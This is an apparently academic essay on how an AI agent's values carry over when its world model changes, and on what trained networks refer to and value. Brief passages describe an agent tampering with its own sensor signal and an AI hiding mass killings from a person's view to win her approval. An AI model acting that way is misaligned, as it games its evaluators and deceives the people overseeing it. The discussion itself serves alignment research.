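*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early attempt to compute bridge maps. De Blanc imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer use that definition to evaluate states. The agent could avoid this problem by caring only about its own sensor inputs,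 which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects that solution because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent that cares about a signal may tamper with it.

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces a sensor reading with some probability. T₀ˣ is the old model's table of probabilities for moving between states after act *x*, and A₀ is its table of probabilities for sensor readings in each state; T₁ˣ and A₁ are the new model's equivalents. De Blanc assumes that both models have the same acts and the same possible readings.

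The bridge map φ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it. A second map goes from old states to new ones, and de Blanc writes it φ⁻¹ even though it may not exactly undo φ. A good pair of maps should satisfy four conditions as nearly as possible:

- φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of the act there and translate back, we should get the new model's prediction.
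- φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ, which is the same test in the other direction.
- A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀, so that matched states produce similar sensor readings.

De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. His method looks for the maps with the smallest total. (His printed formula has an extra factor in the sensor terms, but his text gives the conditions above.)

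He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A simple search from random starting values got stuck on several different answers, but the best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the middle position with each of the two old inner positions with probability about one half. The right end kept utility 1 and every other position had utility 0, as one would hope.

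The corridor is an easy case because its ends differ in two ways. The sensor gives a different reading at each, and moving right repeatedly leads to only one of them. De Blanc does not discuss models with a symmetry, and his measure cannot choose between our two maps for the hay stores. Let σ be the exchange of left and right in the old model. Since σ leaves the old laws and readings as they were, σT₀ˣσ = T₀ˣ and A₀σ = A₀. Now replace φ by σφ and φ⁻¹ by φ⁻¹σ, which turns map A into map B. The translated prediction becomes

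φ⁻¹σT₀ˣσφ = φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ,

which is what it was before. The other three mismatches also stay the same. For waiting and feeding, both maps have a total mismatch of zero, so a search from random starting values would find one or the other by luck.

Adding the levers to the old model does not break the tie. If that model had included them but wrongly treated each as another way to run the feeder, it would still have been symmetric. The calculation would therefore still apply, however differently the new model treated the stores.

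De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. He also wanted φ to be an exact one-to-one match whenever the models have the same structure. No rule can do both for the hay stores, because there are two exact matches and a rule that doesn't use labels can't single out either one.

A rule that ignores labels could instead average maps A and B. If only S1 is full, this half-and-half map assigns probability ½ each to "only left is full" and "only right is full", so the state has utility 5. Either lever is then worth 5. The feeder fills both stores with probability 0.64 and exactly one with probability 0.32, so it is worth 0.64 × 10 + 0.32 × 5 = 8. The robot therefore runs the feeder, which neither map A nor map B recommends.

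Colthurst (2013) worried instead that combining the old utility function with a map would make utility jump as the agent passed from one group of new states to the next. Someone replied that φ yields probabilities, so the average can change smoothly. That is a fair answer, but for the hay stores the average is a new preference, because it counts full stores, which the old utility function never did. Running the feeder makes sense as a precaution for someone who thinks that left is either S1 or S2 but does not know which. If no fact settles which one it is, she has nothing to be unsure about and needs some other reason to average.

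### Diamonds and ghosts

A bridge map can also be hard to find because nothing in the new model quite matches the old item. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this with the diamond maximiser, a program with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems precise, because diamond consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If the program's model has a basic item for each carbon atom, we can write a utility function that counts the carbon items bonded to four others.

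But suppose the program learns nuclear physics, and its new model has protons and neutrons instead of basic carbon atoms. We would like it to conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along. A program that can consider only atomic models might decide that it lives in a world of classical atoms where a giant computer simulates the results of nuclear experiments. Even a program that looks for six protons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. The old utility function doesn't settle this, because the model it was written for had only one kind of carbon.

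John Wentworth, another AI theorist, described a more general version in 2020 and called it "the pointers problem". People mostly care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than patterns of light on their eyes. If we model a person as an expected-utility maximiser, her utility therefore depends on hidden variables in her own world model. A machine meant to help her has a different model, so it has to identify which of its variables, if any, correspond to hers. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She cares about whether mass killings happen, but her rankings depend on what she sees, so the AI may learn to keep the killings out of the news. Her variables may also correspond to nothing in the AI's model, as when somebody wants ghosts to be happy.

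In all these cases, we have to say which item is meant. Two candidates fit equally well for the hay stores, several fit roughly for diamonds, and none fits for ghosts.

### When two agents' hidden variables must match

Wentworth later looked for conditions that guarantee a match. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, present the problem as one that Quine made famous: models with very different internal structures can make exactly the same predictions. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to some observations but explain them by different hidden variables, or latents. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

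- Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two regions that are far apart. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either state. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about either state from the other.

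Suppose Alice's latent satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation. Alice can work hers out from either part, so it consists of information that the two parts share. Bob's latent contains all such information, since otherwise we could still learn something about X₂ from X₁ after knowing Bob's latent. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

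The argument also works in reverse. Suppose Alice's latent satisfies mediation, and she wants a guarantee that it can be computed from any latent Bob might use that also satisfies mediation. Bob could use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be computable from X₁ alone. Since Bob could equally use X₂, it must be computable from X₂ alone too. Alice's latent therefore satisfies redundancy as well as mediation, so only natural latents come with this guarantee.

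The result still holds approximately when the two conditions have small errors. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin of unknown bias and flip it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The side that comes up more often in the first batch nearly satisfies redundancy, because the same side usually comes up more often in the second. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority side, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

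Natural latents are unique only up to relabelling. Alice may record the temperature in Celsius, while Bob uses Fahrenheit or an arbitrary list of code numbers. The translation between their labels is still determined, because both can work out their latents from X₁. If Bob uses Fahrenheit, he gets 68 whenever Alice gets 20, so 20 translates as 68.

For the hay stores, let X₁ and X₂ be two readings of the sensor while the robot waits. The number of full stores is a natural latent, because it can be determined from either reading and nothing else connects the readings. Whether the left store is full is not, because a reading of 1 doesn't determine which store has the hay. The theorem therefore guarantees that the robot can carry over a preference about the number of full stores, but it doesn't guarantee this for the robot's actual preference, which is about the left store.

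If each store had its own gauge, "left is full" could be a natural latent over two readings of the left gauge. But the theorem would then assume that both models already agree about which gauge is which. If someone swapped the gauges when matching the models, and the stores were equally likely to be full, the probabilities would still agree and the theorem would give the wrong translation. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and Relevance*, notes more generally that such results start from a few variables that already correspond, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and extend the agreement to abstract concepts.

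The theorem does not determine whether a preference is about rabbits or rabbit stages, since a variable that records whether a rabbit is in the pen also records whether a rabbit stage is. An agent can carry its preference from one model to another without settling which of these objects the preference is about.

Exact agreement about observations is a demanding condition, since a new model usually replaces an old one because it predicts better. This issue was raised about Wentworth and Lorell's result in the comments on the online post of *Natural Latents*, and the reply conceded that the theorems do not always hold when agents agree only approximately about what they will observe. A version based on program lengths handles approximate agreement better. A reader also pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors come nowhere near determining. Wentworth and Lorell had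 hoped to prove that a stricter kind of natural latent exists whenever a looser, probabilistic kind does, but they found a fatal flaw in their proof and described the problem as still open.

### Results from 2026

A gas has one temperature, but most world models have many hidden variables that bear on different observations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers such models. It favours those that sort information into separate variables, so that one can answer a question about a few observations without consulting every variable. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's, in which a single variable contributes to all the observations. With several variables, the guarantee is weaker. Each variable in one ideal model is a function of its counterpart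 in the other and any of that other model's variables that contribute to all the same observations and more.

Condensation identifies variables by the observations they contribute to, and combines any that contribute to exactly the same observations. The left and right stores both contribute to every reading of the robot's sensor, so condensation treats them as one variable.

For less ideal models, *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) describes two outcomes without full proofs. If the variables of both models contribute to sufficiently different sets of observations, we can pair them one to one. Otherwise, a small group of variables in one model determines each variable in the other. Suppose two models summarise the same random walk by recording the walker's position, each at a different set of times. No position in one list corresponds exactly to a position in the other, but we can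 estimate any position in one list fairly confidently from a few in the other. An agent whose utility depended on one old variable would have to redefine that utility in terms of several new ones.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a method for training a neural network that gives related observations similar internal representations and keeps the overall distribution of those representations Gaussian, or bell-shaped. It proves that in a broad class of worlds, the method recovers the true hidden variables up to a linear map, and that this guarantee holds only if those variables are themselves Gaussian. Exchanging two variables is a linear map, so even where the theorem applies, the first number in the network's representation may not stand for the first hidden variable. We would need something beyond the theorem to attach a utility function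 to the right variable.

### Which store did the robot care about?

The simplest way to choose between maps A and B is to find a sensor or act that distinguishes the stores. Suppose the old model included a lamp that lights exactly when the left store is full, and the new model has the lamp wired to S1. Map A then predicts the lamp correctly and map B does not, so de Blanc's measure favours A. A lever that filled only the left store in the old model would help in the same way. The robot can use such evidence without outside help. But if someone rewires the lamp to S2 before the robot learns its new model, the same evidence will favour the store that the rabbits don't use.

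Causal history can distinguish the stores even when the robot's model does not. Perhaps the designer measured the west store and typed its capacity under "left", then measured the east store and typed the same figure under "right". On a causal theory of reference, the origin of the "left" entry is a reason to say that "left" refers to the west store. The robot can't discover that origin by comparing the laws of its two models, but it might find a record of it in a log.

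The designer may also have had one store in mind. We can ask her which, and she can answer by pointing, since the two stores are in different places. Her gesture doesn't settle whether she means the store or its present stage, but the robot should pull the same lever either way. We can't use description length to determine which store she meant, because "S1 is left" is exactly as long as "S2 is left".

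Intention and history can conflict. Suppose the designer was thinking of the east store but measured the west one by mistake. She wanted the robot to fill the east store, but it is less clear that this is the store the robot values. When we repair the robot, we should go by her intention, because she built it to feed the rabbits. To explain or predict what the robot does, we have to look at how its utility function connects with its sensors, acts and records.

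A robot might have none of these connections. For example, a program might have generated the robot's old model at random, with two interchangeable stores and a utility function that depends on one of them, without anyone having either real store in mind. Maps A and B would then be equally faithful to the robot's old preferences but lead to different acts. Someone would have to decide which store the robot should fill, and nothing about the old utility function could show that the decision was mistaken.

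## What trained AI systems refer to and value

The hay robot has a utility function that a designer typed in, but most current AI systems don't. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers in it until its outputs score well on examples. To find out what such a system refers to or values, we have to study what it does or look at the numbers inside. Some of the puzzles this raises look like Quine's, but a further test can solve them.

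### Snow and wolves, coins and walls

In 2016, the computer scientists Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad image classifier. They used 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which only the wolves had snow behind them, and the classifier learned to label pictures with snow as wolves. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes. It had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the researchers highlighted the parts of the pictures that most affected the predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment shows the kind of mistake that a test can expose, though it is too old to show how good image classifiers are now.

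Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares this classifier with Quine's linguist and argues that "wolf" designates snow for the machine because the machine faces the inscrutability of reference. But one photograph of a wolf on grass can separate wolves from snow. The classifier is like a linguist who has heard "gavagai" only on snowy days and needs to hear it in other weather. By contrast, if a classifier answered "rabbit" to all and only pictures of rabbits, no picture could show whether its answer was about rabbits or rabbit stages, because every picture of one is a picture of the other.

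In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a similar mistake in an agent trained to play a video game. During training, the coin it had to reach was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the wall at the end. No level could separate coins from coin stages in this way.

| Two accounts of a system | Do they pick out the same possible worlds? | What would separate them? |
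|---|---|---|
| it detects wolves, or it detects snow | no | a picture of a wolf on grass |
| it heads for the coin, or for the wall | no | a level with the coin somewhere else |
| it wants the rabbit in the sealed shed fed, or hungry, with its beliefs swapped to match | no | nothing that it does |
| it wants Flop in the pen, or wants Flop's complement to be the complement of something in the pen | yes | no fact about which worlds it prefers or what it does |

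### Peano, Robespierre and postage stamps

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues. One may doubt that the words of a model trained only on text refer to anything. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) answers this doubt with the example of Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". It was Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. His word refers to Peano because other people's use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone, because their marks would have no such connection to Peano.

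A model's training text has the same kind of history, so Mandelkern and Linzen think the model's word "Peano" may refer to Peano too. They leave open whether a language model belongs to our speech community, as Luke does, and whether it has even the minimal intention to use words as other speakers do.

If they are right, a causal theory of reference rules out most proxy functions but not rabbit stages, for language models as well as for people.

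It is also unclear whether a model that learns only from text can refer to rabbits, because it is connected to them only through sentences. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that a long causal chain is still a causal chain. They add that representation doesn't require a single chain from thing to sign. A barometer represents a coming storm, although the storm neither causes the reading nor results from it. Allowing more kinds of causal relation makes it easier for a model to refer to rabbits, but also makes it harder to exclude other referents. Since sentences about rabbits can be false, we can test whether an agent that says it wants rabbits to thrive would settle for false reports that they are thriving.

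Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make its reference much less determinate than a person's. "Robin", for instance, refers to one bird in Britain and another in America. This is a more ordinary problem than Quine's, which would remain even if everyone used "robin" for the same bird.

A name's past use can't directly explain what it refers to when a model has just invented it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 has to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for them, and state true facts about them. GPT-4 describes "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although probably nobody had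 used it for him before.

The other words in the description do have a history, and they seem to connect the new name with Robespierre. But if we reinterpret all of them together, so that "served on the Committee of Public Safety" applies to the proxies of its members, then "Marion Starlight" names Robespierre's proxy and the description is still true. Proxy functions can therefore reinterpret the new name if they can reinterpret the older words in its description.

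Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think that reference matters less than this debate suggests. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or consist of the pheromones of intelligent ants. It would still be a stamp, roughly, because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. They conclude that the meaning of "stamp" comes mainly from its conceptual role, which consists of its relations to concepts like payment and delivery, and that reference is just one optional part of this role. A language model can learn many of these relations from text.

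They also say that the right relationships between concepts let you determine what a word refers to. The permutation theorem shows that relations between words cannot determine reference alone. If a proxy function reinterprets "stamp", "letter", "attached to" and all the other words together, each sentence still follows from the same sentences, so every conceptual role stays the same. One could extend the role of "stamp" to include how people respond to the stamps they see and handle. That might exclude some proxies, but only by relying on causal relations between people and stamps.

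Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that shows a milder form of the problem. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early text-only model, grids of 0s containing a single 1, with sample answers giving the direction of the 1. After samples for north and east alone, the model could also answer for south and west, even when the grids were rotated so that the words no longer matched their usual directions. Rotation preserves the relations between "north", "east", "south" and "west", so the model needed the samples to tell which direction each word named. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone does not settle reference, because several networks of physical properties can share one structure.

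### Desires as the best explanation

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if, and only if, the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald say that a good explanation must be sufficiently simple and predict what the system would do in a wide range of circumstances. A desire for coffee is a far simpler explanation of why someone buys a cup than a description of her cells would be. But a desire to reach the ground is no simpler an explanation of an apple's fall than gravity, and it predicts less accurately.

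Lederman and Mahowald say that we can explain a model's use of "Marion Starlight" by supposing that it intends the name to stand for Robespierre. They argue that this is evidence, for anyone who gives interpretationism some credence, that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that every viable interpretationist theory ascribes beliefs and desires to language agents, systems that use a language model to decide what to do. Many of these theories also ascribe them to simpler systems. Some might even ascribe them to thermometers, which is a reason to add further conditions.

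Suppose a language agent does have desires in this sense. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that an agent desires that P when it is disposed to do things that would generally make P true, provided its beliefs were correct. This definition refers only to whole propositions, so a proxy function doesn't affect it, and the demand for a simple explanation counts only weakly against cosmic complements. Interpretationism can therefore imply that an agent has desires without determining which objects they are about.

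It can also be hard to say which worlds a language model prefers. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. They suggest that each conversation may involve a different agent, so that one wants to write good poetry and another wants to win at chess. Alternatively, they suggest, there may be a single agent that has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

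We can test these replies against each other. Suppose a user makes clear during a chess game that she would be happier if she won. An agent that only wants to win will keep playing its best moves, while one that wants to please her has a reason to lose. The result would not be conclusive, because an agent that wants to please her may believe that she would secretly despise an easy win. Still, we can vary the situation and see whether this explanation still fits, whereas no change in the situation would help us decide whether an agent refers to rabbits or to their complements.

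### Reading the numbers inside

We can examine a neural network's internal states much more closely than a person's. Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes it easier to apply representationalism, the view that beliefs and desires are internal states that represent things and play the right part in producing behaviour.

One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without ever seeing a board or the rules. Researchers led by Kenneth Li trained probes, which are separate programs that try to read information from a network's internal numbers. The probes could identify each square as black, white or blank from those numbers, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The researchers then changed the numbers so that a probe would read a square differently, and the model's choice of moves changed to match. So the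 model was using this information, and the probes weren't just computing the board from a record of the moves.

The researchers supplied the names of the squares. If they had trained each probe to report the mirror-image square instead, the error rate over the whole board would have been the same. We can still say that an internal state is about F5, because the model updates it when "F5" appears in the list of moves. But we can't tell from this connection whether the state represents a black disc or a momentary stage of one.

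Researchers would also like to find the algorithm that a network uses. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study a popular test for this. One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm for this task uses one inner variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Kristi, the giver, was named second, so the answer is "Juana".

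To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers look for an alignment map, which translates the network's internal state into a new set of numbers and assigns some of them to the inner variable. They run the network on a second sentence, in which the giver is named first, and copy the numbers for that variable into the first run. They then translate the result back into an internal state and let the network finish. If the output is now "Kristi", it matches what the algorithm would produce after the same change. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

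Sutter and colleagues prove that, if any alignment map is allowed, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that performs the task. They assume that:

- there are no more possible inputs than whole numbers;
- the internal state at each layer identifies the input;
- at each layer, some internal state leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's steps.

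Roughly, the result holds because a map built with complete information about the network can recover the input from the internal state, run the algorithm on that input itself, and return an internal state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

They even found such maps in experiments with networks that could not do the task. They used language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Only the larger models learned to complete the sentences. Yet with a sufficiently complex map, the algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly before training, when their parameters were random. For the largest model, the most complex map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

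The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the space of internal states but not bend it. With these maps, accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for the idea that networks store information linearly, but say they cannot formalize this intuition. Other researchers have found information that networks seem to store non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. More complex maps, however, can find an algorithm that the network doesn't implement.

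### How many explanations fit one small network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests single out one explanation even in a tiny network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then listed all its circuits, meaning parts of the network that might compute XOR alone, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, or 45,543 in all.

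They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that matched them. Both algorithms matched perfectly, with 159 different matches in total.

The problem got worse in larger networks: as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not remove the problem. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow the readings to one either. These networks are tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger networks might behave differently, but say someone would have to show why.

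These rival explanations are unlike a rabbit and its proxy because further experiments on the network might rule some of them out. Méloux and colleagues excluded the simplest kind of permutation from their count by ignoring readings that merely swapped the labels 0 and 1. The remaining readings differed in which gates the network computes or where it computes them.

An unrestricted alignment map is like an interpretation that makes a whole body of beliefs true of numbers. In both cases, the interpreter can build so much into the map that the result hardly depends on what is being interpreted. Allowing only linear maps resembles Lewis's preference for natural properties, since both restrictions exclude candidates that fit the data.

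But new data can support a limit on alignment maps. In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and found that its accuracy was low on sentences with different names, so the map had not captured a general method in the network. A proxy function cannot fail in this way, because the rule that assigns a complement to every rabbit we have seen also assigns one to the next rabbit.

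Even if researchers found the one correct algorithm inside a network, they could not tell from the algorithm which objects the network's variables are about. Researchers supply labels such as "rabbit in the pen", and the algorithm would work the same way if they wrote "rabbit stage in the pen" instead.

Examining the agent's internal states may help more with the rabbit in the shed, where on one interpretation the agent wants the rabbit fed and on the other it wants the rabbit hungry. Suppose the agent has also dealt with rabbits it could see, and we find an internal state that becomes active when it sees a well-fed rabbit. Suppose the same state also makes the agent press the button when it predicts that pressing will activate the state. This would be good evidence that it wants the rabbit fed. Someone could still claim that the state means "fed" when the rabbit is visible and "hungry" when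 it is in the shed, but they would have to explain why the meaning changes.

### Utilities measured in sentences

Researchers can also measure a language model's preferences by asking it to choose. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) with 500 short descriptions of outcomes. They gave each model two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer. They repeated the questions with the order reversed, because models sometimes pick whichever option comes first.

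They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Their method gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for answers that vary from one trial to the next. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If it does so only half the time, these numbers are wrong.

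Larger models gave more coherent answers, and the largest rarely preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. For instance, GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Other work from 2025 gives reasons for caution. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that leading models' preferences, as measured by surveys, were highly unstable when the questions were presented differently. Forcing a model to answer "A" or "B" can also make it seem to have a preference when it has none, because it can't say that it is indifferent, and a slight habit of wording may tip the answer one way.

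Data on a model's preferences rank descriptions of outcomes, but the question is which states of the world the model values. If there are ten rabbits and each either survives or dies, "Nine of the ten rabbits survive" and "One of the ten rabbits dies" are true in the same worlds. If a model consistently prefers the first description to the second, its answers don't come from a ranking of worlds alone. Researchers can check for this by rewording the outcomes, and by giving an agent real tasks to see whether it brings about the outcomes it said it preferred.

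This sensitivity to wording does not reveal which objects a model values. Suppose a model prefers "There is a rabbit in the pen" to "There is an undetached rabbit part in the pen", although the two are true in the same worlds. We have measured a preference for one sentence over another, not for rabbits over their parts, and a proxy function reinterprets the words in both sentences. The model would give the same answers if "rabbit" applied to the complements of rabbits and "undetached rabbit part" to the complements of their parts.
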